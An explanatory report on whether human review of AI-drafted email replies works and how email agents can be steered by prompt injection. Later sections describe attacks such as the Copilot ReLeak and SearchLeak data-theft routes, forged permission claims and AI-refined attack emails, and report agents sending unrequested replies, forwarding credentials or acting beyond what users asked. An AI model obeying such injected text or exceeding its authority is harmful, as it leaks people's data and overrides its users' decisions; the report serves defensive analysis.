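If the AI drafts 300 replies a day with an error rate of 5%, and reviewers detect 60% of the wrong drafts, they stop nine of the 15 and six wrong replies go out every day. The formula gives a misspelt name the same weight as a missed emergency, and it leaves out any errors that reviewers add.

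The detection rate is hard to measure in ordinary work because reviewers don't record the errors they miss. Researchers therefore plant errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers correct.

### Doctors and AI-drafted replies

The study closest to email review is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply that they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors.

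Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed the signs of a possible blood clot. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed the error. On average, doctors missed the errors in two thirds of these drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent it unedited, so at least 20% must have edited it without correcting the error. A high editing rate therefore doesn't prove careful review, because reviewers may polish the wording without checking the facts. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered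 the drafts safe to use.

This was a small simulation with no real patients. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the results do not show how many mistakes they would have made writing without AI. But the doctors were reviewing messages in their own field, and more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so they had more reason to become suspicious than someone reviewing a typical mailbox.

### Experts given wrong suggestions

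Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the supposed AI rating was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

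People do much better when their task is to find mistakes. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports a test on 200 radiology reports seeded with common errors, such as confusing left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89% of the errors and less senior doctors caught 80%. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, residents (doctors still in training) caught about 52% and more senior radiologists caught 69% to 94%.

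Those reports were not AI-drafted replies, and some of the seeded errors could be spotted from the text alone, so the comparison with Biro's study is loose. Still, someone told to find an error probably reads differently from someone asked whether a message can be sent.

### Errors of omission

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), on lawyers' use of AI, distinguishes errors that appear in a draft from omissions. A reviewer can look up a doubtful citation but can find a missing one only by redoing the research, because nothing in the draft points to it. In the accounts@ inbox, a draft might read perfectly well and promise payment on Friday without mentioning that the supplier must first send a corrected invoice.

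Biro's doctors caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and other errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which collects published detection rates. By the argument above, they should have missed omissions more often. In another study the paper cites, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, so giving reviewers the source does not ensure that they find what is missing.

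### Customer service chats

The main evidence from customer service is a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard queries, while they answered the other chats themselves. The remaining 345 worked without the agent. Software flagged chats that were going badly, and supervisors could also take over on their own judgement.

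Chats became shorter on average, and about as many customers came back with the same problem. But customers gave substantially lower ratings to the types of chat that the agent could handle. Human intervention preserved quality when the agent had reached a technical limit. It worked less well when the software alerted a worker because the customer was already frustrated. In those chats, workers sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. They did better when they stepped in early on their own initiative.

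Pay may have played a part, since Alibaba paid for these chats by volume, without the quality bonus that applied to the others, so workers had little financial reason to rescue a bad one. The study measured customer satisfaction rather than how many errors supervisors caught, and the agent is now two years old. The finding on timing favours approval before sending, because the reviewer can correct a draft before the customer sees it.

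### Approval prompts for AI agents

Coding agents ask for permission often enough to produce a lot of data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to the requests.

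That figure proves little by itself, because most commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, swapped the text of one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk.

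Experienced users often stop approving individual steps. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, which summarises the same study, puts the figure above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in, which resembles the monitoring position.

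Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust, which weakens the suggestion that developers should automate whatever users always approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

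*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment closer to office work. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated personal agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of those seven. Most approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only a fifth let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling. Participants reported feeling in control whichever approval system they used, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that review works.

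### How far a coding prompt resembles an email

Email reviewers should do better than Anthropic's testers because they read ordinary language, while a developer sees a technical command whose effects may be hard to work out. Reviewing mail may also be their main task for that hour, whereas approving a command interrupts a developer's other work.

The dangerous command was visible in the prompt, but a wrong payment date looks the same as a right one until someone opens the invoice record. Both tasks also involve a long run of harmless items that reviewers can clear with one click each, and fatigue grows under these conditions. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too low for email, though the 5% after 50 prompts is a reason to worry about anyone who approves drafts all morning.

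The next table applies some of these detection rates to the 15 wrong drafts in the opening example.

| People tested | Share they caught | Wrong replies sent each day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Testers shown one dangerous command | 14% | 13 |
| Doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies | 33% | 10 |
| People approving every action of a personal agent | 60% | 6 |
| Radiologists asked to find seeded errors | 80–89% | 2 to 3 |

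### Why better drafts may get less checking

A better AI lowers *e*, but it may also lower *d*. According to Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. A reviewer who finds an error every hour or so, because one draft in 20 is wrong, has a reason to keep looking, but if only one in 500 is wrong, weeks of careful reading may turn up almost nothing.

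Checking less can also be a sensible use of time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, fixing it takes *R* minutes, and letting it through costs *c* minutes later on. Each further minute of checking finds a remaining error with a chance of about 1/κ and then saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking stops being worthwhile when the chance that an error remains has fallen to

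κ / (*c* − *R*)

This threshold does not depend on how many drafts were wrong initially. Suppose an error in a mailbox takes one minute to find and two to fix, but takes up 52 minutes if it is sent. The threshold is 1/50, or 2%.

| Drafts that are wrong | Errors the reviewer catches | Wrong replies out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 6 |
| 4% | 50% | 6 |
| 2.5% | 20% | 6 |
| 2% | 0% | 6 |
| 1% | 0% | 3 |

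Cutting the AI's error rate from 5% to 2.5% makes the reviewer faster, but customers receive just as many wrong replies. Quality improves only when the error rate falls below 2%, and at that point the reviewer no longer checks at all.

In the model, the reviewer knows the true error rate and considers all the consequences of a mistake. If 5% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes only 2.5% are, they check accordingly and catch only 20% of the errors, so 12 wrong replies go out each day. A reviewer who never deals with the resulting complaints may also underestimate *c*, which has a similar effect. This could easily happen in a shared mailbox, where a different colleague may answer the complaint.

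Lijo tested how false confidence affects AI reviewers, not people. An AI checked figures in business briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. If people respond the same way, telling reviewers the measured error rate would be an easy precaution.

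### Measures that researchers have tested

Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning has done little good. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, good AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors, but biased suggestions removed much of the benefit, and showing the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. This evidence therefore gives little support to Zoho's proposal to show reviewers the agent's stated reasons.

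Pointing reviewers to specific gaps looks more promising. *CARE* (2026) tested software that flags sentences in a medical record that an AI summary may have wrongly left out. All three clinicians covered more of the real omissions with the flags than without them. This measure included omissions that only the software had flagged, but the clinicians also highlighted more omissions themselves. The result is preliminary because all three clinicians were co-authors of the paper. For email, similar software could list each question in the customer's message and mark any that the draft does not answer.

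A second automated check can find errors that people miss. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, AI checkers found inconsistencies in published cancer guidelines that human reviewers had missed. AI checkers are much worse at finding omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the best method caught 37% of the clinical notes from which one fact had been removed, and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete notes.

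People and software also tend to miss the same things. Anthropic's check let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those. An organisation therefore cannot assume that a human who catches 60% of errors will catch 60% of the errors the software misses.

The evidence on workload is mixed. Detection fell over Anthropic's long sessions, which suggests that shorter ones would help. But in Yan's experiment, a model cleared the safer actions first for some participants, cutting their prompts from 18 to ten. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who saw every prompt. The session took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make the whole system less safe, but this result comes from simulating a mathematical model,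 not from observing reviewers.

### Measures that rest on advice

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. It also advises against assigning review to anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. For the accounts@ inbox, that could rule out a clerk whose bonus depends on clearing the queue.

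IMDA advises organisations to keep approval requests short and to state the risk clearly. For high-risk actions, it suggests requiring a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects. In the accounts@ inbox, a short summary should appear next to the invoice record, not replace it. The justification would have to name what the reviewer checked, or reviewers will soon paste in the same sentence every time.

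Planting known errors is mainly a way to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Biro and Anthropic used it this way, but their studies do not show whether regular planting makes reviewers more careful. A team could add 30 faulty drafts over a month, with the sending service set to refuse them even if someone clicks "approve". If reviewers caught 18, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, but with so few drafts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 77%. Reviewers should know that the practice exists, but not which drafts are planted.

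Organisations could also ask reviewers for a judgement before showing them the draft. For example, a reviewer would read the supplier's message, look up the invoice and note "disputed, no date yet", then open the AI's reply and compare the two. This should make it harder for a confidently worded draft to influence the first judgement. The mammogram results are a reason to consider this approach, but they do not show that it works. On routine mail, it would also take up much of the time the draft was meant to save.

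### Why defenders would keep the review

Supporters of human approval can accept nearly all of this evidence and still want a person to check the replies. If reviewers caught errors at the same rate as Biro's doctors, they would stop five of the 15 wrong replies that would otherwise go out each day. If one of those five told a parent that a seriously ill child had a stomach bug, the clinic would consider the check worthwhile.

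In real workplaces, staff do not always accept what the AI offers. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and nearly always needed to edit those they used. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial, AI drafts that clinicians had edited generally scored higher for quality than documents written manually. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received an AI's assessment with those of doctors who had not, and found no sign that doctors simply adopted the AI's content.

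This evidence is encouraging but indirect. None of these results shows what share of the wrong drafts clinicians caught, and Biro's doctors edited some faulty drafts without removing the error. Clinicians may also have edited often only because the drafts were poor. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real patient conversations, which found that AI drafts were often too long and contained irrelevant or inaccurate details. As drafts improve, the obvious faults that keep reviewers alert will become rarer.

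Anthropic's data also suggest that people pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of its proposed plans, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users will have rejected a plan because they changed their minds, not because it contained an error. Even so, the difference is a reason to ask people about fewer, more substantial decisions, which supports the monitoring position's tiers more than it supports requiring approval for every acknowledgement.

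Defenders of review also argue that it keeps staff able to do the work. If the AI fails or the organisation withdraws it, someone still has to know how to answer a supplier with a disputed invoice. IMDA warns that a loss of skills can threaten business continuity. But reading a finished reply takes less skill than working out the answer, and a reviewer who mostly clicks "approve" may lose the skill anyway. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. A team could have staff answer one message in 20 from scratch. If a colleague then checked those replies in the same way as the AI's, the team would also learn how often people get the answer wrong on their own.

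## Whether hostile email can be stopped from steering the AI

Most of the wrong replies discussed so far are accidents. A hostile email is written to cause a wrong reply, and its sender can keep rewriting it until it works.

Anyone who knows a shared mailbox's address can write to it, and organisations publish addresses such as enquiries@ for that purpose. An email agent reads whatever arrives, often before staff do. Its language model receives the builder's instructions, the current request and the stranger's email as a single stream of text. Software marks where each part starts, and developers train models to give the builder's instructions priority. But this priority is only a learned tendency, which prompt injection exploits, and nothing enforces it the way a mail server enforces a permission.

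### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls three conditions that together make data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. An agent that handles an accounts@ inbox normally meets all three, because it can read suppliers' bank details, receive email from strangers, and reply to them. If the organisation completely removes any one condition, an attacker can no longer use a hostile email to steal data through the agent.

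An image, a link, a calendar invitation or a saved file can carry data to an outsider, as well as a reply, but these routes are easier to overlook.

The three conditions apply only to data theft. A hostile email could also get the agent to archive a complaint or tell staff that the firm has already paid an invoice, neither of which requires a way to send data out.

### Copilot from EchoLeak to ReLeak

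Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using the work email, chats and files that its user can open. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly found ways to steal data through it.

Aim Labs, a security research team, published the first of these, EchoLeak, in June 2025. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Copilot's automated processing could trigger the attack without the victim opening the email or clicking on anything. Microsoft had restricted the sites from which Copilot's answers could load images. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* explains that the researchers got round this by relaying the data through Microsoft's servers, which were on the approved list.

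SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw found by the security company Varonis, became public in June 2026. An attack needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Phishing filters may struggle to detect such a link, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance describes three linked weaknesses: Copilot treated text in the link as a request, an image in its answer loaded before software had cleaned the answer, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, passed the data on. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) lists another Copilot flaw, also exploited through a crafted link, that Microsoft patched in August.

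On 3 December 2026, Simonovich disclosed three more flaws on behalf of Cato AI Labs (formerly Aim Labs) in *ReLeak* (2026). In all three, the attacker sends an email that the victim never opens. When the victim later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email and follows its hidden instructions. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three ways the data then left: through an image in the answer, a link in a document that Copilot saved, and program code that Copilot ran.

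| Flaw | What the user had to do | What an attacker could reach | Controls that failed | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Nothing beyond normal use of Copilot | Any data in Copilot's context, the text it is working with | List of approved image sites | By 11 June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Click one link | Emails, stored files and one-time sign-in codes | Handling of text in links; cleaning of answers; limits on images | Early June 2026 |
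| ReLeak, images | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Emails, chats and files open to the user | Injection filter; limits on images | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, saved files | The same | The same | Injection filter; background processing of files | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | The same | The same | Injection filter; network isolation | 17 September 2026 |

AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Cato knows of no real attacks using ReLeak, and Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used EchoLeak. This is only partly reassuring, because a customer would have had trouble noticing a theft that sent traffic to Microsoft's own addresses. Criminals do use prompt injection elsewhere. ClawSafety, a benchmark paper on agent safety, cites a December 2025 case in which a security company found a malicious injection on a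 live web page.

Microsoft's fixes closed particular routes for leaking data, and researchers then found others. SecurityLab's *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (2026) notes that the image flaw in ReLeak used a channel similar to SearchLeak's, but without requiring a click. According to Faisal, Cato attributes the flaws to Copilot's inability to reliably distinguish untrusted content from legitimate instructions. Each new ability, such as saving files or running code, also created another way to leak data. Cato sells AI security, so it benefits from this diagnosis, but three flaws within months of SearchLeak support it.

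### Why approving outgoing mail does not stop these leaks

The ReLeak attacks did not need Copilot or its user to send any email, so an approval gate on outgoing mail would not have stopped them. In Cato's tests of the saved-file flaw, Microsoft's servers passed the data on one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the user never opened the file.

Drafts can leak data in a similar way. If a draft contains an image hosted on an outside server, opening the draft can send data to that server, and rejecting the draft afterwards does not undo the leak. A link normally leaks data only when someone follows it, but some programs fetch a preview automatically. The reviewer may also see only the link's text, not the full address behind it.

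Willison (2026) describes a related flaw in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could email its own user without approval. These emails could contain outside images, so opening one could send data to an attacker. The data could include ready-made download links for the user's files, which would let the attacker download them.

Software therefore has to remove outside images and unapproved links before anyone opens the draft. A simple alternative is to show reviewers plain text with link previews turned off. The approval gate can still stop a reply that states the stolen information openly, if the reviewer notices it.

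### How instructions change an agent's resistance to phishing

A phishing email can fool an AI agent even if it contains no instructions for the AI. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested how much this depends on the agent's standing instructions. Eleven models judged 2,000 artificial emails under ten sets of instructions, making 220,000 decisions about whether to proceed with the links in an email or block them. Half of the emails were phishing and contained real malicious links.

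GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions put security first, and 97% when they put efficiency first. The averages across all 11 models show what this caution costs:

| Emphasis of the instructions | Phishing let through | Genuine mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

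The efficiency instructions described an executive assistant whose main concern was avoiding delays. A manager setting up an agent for a busy mailbox could easily write something similar without thinking of it as a security decision.

Litvak then told the models to check whether the links in an email led to the sender's own domain. GPT-4o-mini now caught 93.7% of the phishing and blocked only 3.8% of the genuine mail. But when attackers had registered a domain and used it for both the sender's address and the link, it caught only 30.1%. The rule also fails on genuine mail that links to another company's site. In a separate test on 100 such emails, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72. An accounts@ agent with this rule might reject the invoices of every supplier that sends them through an online accounting service.

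The test left out the larger reasoning models, which would probably judge better, but even they cannot tell from an email alone who registered a domain last week. Litvak recommends giving agents outside checks, such as a domain's age or a list of known threats. When a team changes an agent's instructions, it should test the agent on both phishing and unusual genuine mail, because testing on only one would miss the change's effect on the other.

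### Strangers and trusted colleagues

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had access to email and files in simulated workplaces, including a finance team and a clinic. Forty of its 120 attacks arrive by email, and the rest use web pages or the agent's own instruction files. With the OpenClaw software, the email attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 55% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 60% against Kimi K2.5, 67.5% against DeepSeek V3 and 75% against GPT-5.1.

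An ordinary hostile email would probably succeed less often than these test emails did, because the researchers went through several generations of failed designs before they had emails that worked consistently. A determined attacker could do the same, but most criminals sending bulk mail would not.

The agents rejected requests from unknown addresses however the sender worded them. They were much more likely to accept a message that seemed to come from a colleague, especially the user's direct manager. In a small follow-up test, the researchers replaced colleagues' names in the workplace files with job titles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then leaked 19 of 40 planted secrets, compared with all 40 with the names present. The agent seems to have treated a familiar name as evidence that a request was genuine.

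Judging emails by their sender works poorly for a shared mailbox. An address like enquiries@ exists to answer strangers, so its AI agent cannot simply reject their messages. In accounts@, the most dangerous message may come from a supplier's real address after someone has hijacked the account. Checks on the sender's address can expose a forged address, but they will pass this message because the address is genuine.

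Both the model and the software around it matter when choosing a product. In the tests on OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases, so some models can consistently avoid particular harmful actions. Email attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 62.5% of the time when it ran on another agent program, Nanobot. A vendor's safety figures for a model therefore don't show how safe the finished email agent is.

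Attacks also worked better late in long sessions. In eight of the finance cases, the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 50% in ten-turn sessions to 77.5% in 64-turn sessions. Starting a new session for each email thread might therefore help, and it would also keep one customer's message out of another's conversation.

### Training models and filtering mail

An organisation can combine four kinds of defence. Vendors mostly supply the first two, and the other two depend on how the organisation builds and connects the agent.

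| Defence | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The model learns to ignore instructions in outside text | It can still believe a false claim |
| Filter | Software looks for hostile messages before the model reads them | It misses new kinds of attack and blocks some genuine mail |
| Separation | The component that reads mail cannot choose actions | Hostile mail can still supply false information |
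| Removing a condition | The agent has no private data, no untrusted mail or no way to send data out | It can do fewer jobs |

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist prompt injection. Neither SecAlign nor the ordinary model sent an email in response to 4,300 attacks that people wrote for a public contest. But when asked to flag suspicious content, SecAlign flagged only 54.6% of the attacks, while the ordinary model flagged 89.8%.

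The researchers also gave both models business emails that invited a reply, although the user had asked only for a summary. The ordinary model replied to about half of them, and SecAlign replied to more than 85%. So the training had not taught SecAlign to do only what the user asked. SecAlign is based on Llama 3.3, which is now an old model. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply to fewer than 1% of the emails.

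A filter that checks only the email cannot determine whether the user gave the assistant permission to act. Half of the emails falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission, and Meta's two Prompt Guard filters could barely distinguish these from the rest. They scored between 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, built a detector that also compares the email with the user's request. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. With a strict limit on false alarms, the new detector averaged an F1 of 0.406 across five test sets, while the best of five existing detectors averaged 0.216. But on one set of 1,272 attacks, it caught only 2.33%. A looser setting caught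 all of them but wrongly flagged 28% of a set of harmless messages that resembled attacks.

GPT-4.1 mini, a general language model, did better overall when asked to judge each message. It caught 75% of the same 1,272 attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the harmless messages. A newer model would probably catch more. But a model used as a filter has to read the hostile text, so an attacker can try to steer it too.

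Tests on familiar attacks also make detectors look better than they are. Hashmi and colleagues used data from the same contest to train a detector to predict which emails would get an agent to use a tool. It scored 0.527 on a random sample, but only 0.077 when trained on the contest's first phase and tested on the second.

Across both phases, contestants made about 460,000 attempts, and 0.72% achieved everything the attacker wanted. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them at that success rate would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that stops most hostile emails is useful against bulk attacks but protects much less against a persistent sender.

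Hashmi and colleagues recommend checking the agent's proposed action as well as the incoming text. They found it easier to predict whether a tool call would contain the attacker's address than whether an email would trigger a call at all. The high score for the first prediction, 0.939, is partly misleading, because most calls the agent made contained that address. Their recommendation is still sound, because ordinary software can compare a recipient with the supplier records without guessing what the email's author intended.

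### The argument that agents may always fall for it

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that better detection of hidden instructions will not solve the problem. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command. The agent should pay only if the approval is real, and it may have no way to check.

Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the approval is real and paying is right. In the other, an attacker has invented it. Because the agent sees the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability, *p*. If the request is genuine, the agent wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *p*. If it is false, the agent wrongly pays with probability *p*. The two error rates always add up to 1:

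(1 − *p*) + *p* = 1

If an agent cannot tell fraudulent payment requests from genuine ones and pays 10% of them, it blocks about 90% of the genuine ones. Making it more cautious would stop more fraudulent payments but also block more genuine ones.

The researchers also had an AI write attacks on an email assistant and revise them after each failure. The user had asked the assistant only to read mail, and an attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email anyway. The revised emails succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the originals. The most common method was to make a stranger's claim of permission look like an earlier message from the user. Without any changes, the best of these emails also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

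The attacking AI knew the assistant's instructions and could make up to 15 attempts in each of three runs. An outsider would usually know less, although every reply from a shared mailbox gives a sender some feedback. Attackers could also realistically use AI to revise failed attempts. Cato found the ReLeak flaws by having AI agents study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next test.

One good answer to the argument is that the proof applies only when the agent cannot tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this, and say that whether such pairs of situations exist depends on what a particular agent can verify. If the firm records approvals in its expenses system, the agent can tell the situations apart by looking there and ignoring the sentence in the email.

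The agent also does not have to decide alone. Suppose one in 1,000 requests to change a supplier's bank details is fraudulent, and each successful fraud costs £20,000. Acting on the email alone costs an average of £20 per request. Phoning the supplier on a number already on file might take £2 of staff time, so the firm should phone every time. Wrongly resending a receipt to the address on record costs almost nothing, so a call would not be worth the staff time.

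The 96.7% figure also depends on the assistant having a tool its task did not require. An assistant that could only read email could not have sent anything. Clear instructions helped as well. In a test without an attacker, a colleague's email combined a permitted request with one to write to an outsider. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that external messages needed sign-off, both rates fell to zero, although the older GPT-5.2 still wrote to the outsider in 12% of cases.

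Litvak is more optimistic, concluding from the phishing tests that organisations can manage the trade-off between security and usefulness. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian would reply that each check covers only some claims, and attackers can always invent new ones. Both views seem right. No agent can judge every claim correctly from the email alone, but an organisation can decide which claims the agent may act on without a check.

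Newer models do better. Without the sign-off instruction, GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, nearly twice as often as GPT-5.4. Later models have replaced all those tested, so the exact success rates are probably out of date. The proof does not depend on the model's ability, because even an expert cannot tell from an email alone whether the department head approved a refund.

### Separating the reader from the actor

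Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL on the assumption that hostile text will sometimes manipulate the model that reads it. One model receives only the user's request and writes the steps to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted email, but it has no tools and can only return information. Ordinary software runs the steps, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks uses that the organisation's policy forbids. A hostile email might still change an invoice number, but it cannot add a step that forwards the thread to a stranger.

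In a shared mailbox, the incoming email usually starts the process, so there is no trusted request from a user. The organisation has to write the steps in advance for each type of message, as in the earlier example of a reader that passes on only a category and an invoice number. Before replying, the software should confirm that the invoice belongs to the sender's company. Otherwise a stranger could learn about another supplier's invoice by quoting its number.

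Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that strict separation makes an agent less useful. If nothing in an email may influence what the agent does, the agent will ignore the department head's approval even when it is real. This is a fair criticism of an agent meant to handle everything, but in a staffed mailbox the software can pass the refund request to a colleague, who checks the approval. The organisation loses some automation, but only on messages where a false claim could cost it money.

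Even with separation, a badly worded or hostile email can still get the wrong label when the reading model chooses between "complaint" and "routine query". This matters most when someone wants a warning about themselves to go unread, because the sender of a real complaint has no reason to disguise it.

### Removing a condition altogether

Removing one of the three conditions gives the strongest protection against theft, because it works even if the model fails to recognise an attack. Which condition an organisation can remove depends on the mailbox.

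An internal IT helpdesk can refuse all mail from outside the organisation, which keeps out most untrusted text. Some will still get in when staff forward a suspicious message to ask whether it is safe, so the helpdesk's AI agent should not process forwarded mail or attachments automatically.

Access to private data is the easiest condition to remove for enquiries@. An agent that answers questions about opening hours needs the current message and the organisation's public information, but not the rest of the mailbox. A hostile email might still produce a rude or false reply, but the agent would have no one else's information to reveal. The organisation would have to pass the agent one message at a time, because permission to read the mailbox would include everyone's correspondence.

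An agent that only sorts mail can work without a way to send data out. It needs no web access or permission to send email, and it can return a label from a fixed list instead of free text, such as a summary, which could contain a link that leaks data.

An agent that answers suppliers in accounts@ has to read outside mail, consult payment records and send replies. The organisation can therefore only narrow these abilities, using the limits on data, recipients and replies described earlier. Someone who had hijacked a supplier's account could then still learn when the firm will pay, but could not obtain the bank details.

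## Who is responsible for what the AI sends

Access limits, filters and reviewers cannot stop every wrong reply, even in combination. The organisation is nearly always responsible to the customer or supplier who receives one. It is less clear how far careful governance helps the organisation defend itself, and how it should divide responsibility among its staff and the AI vendor.

### The Air Canada chatbot

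The best-known case concerns a website chatbot, not email. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the chatbot as saying that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

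Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Customers also had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

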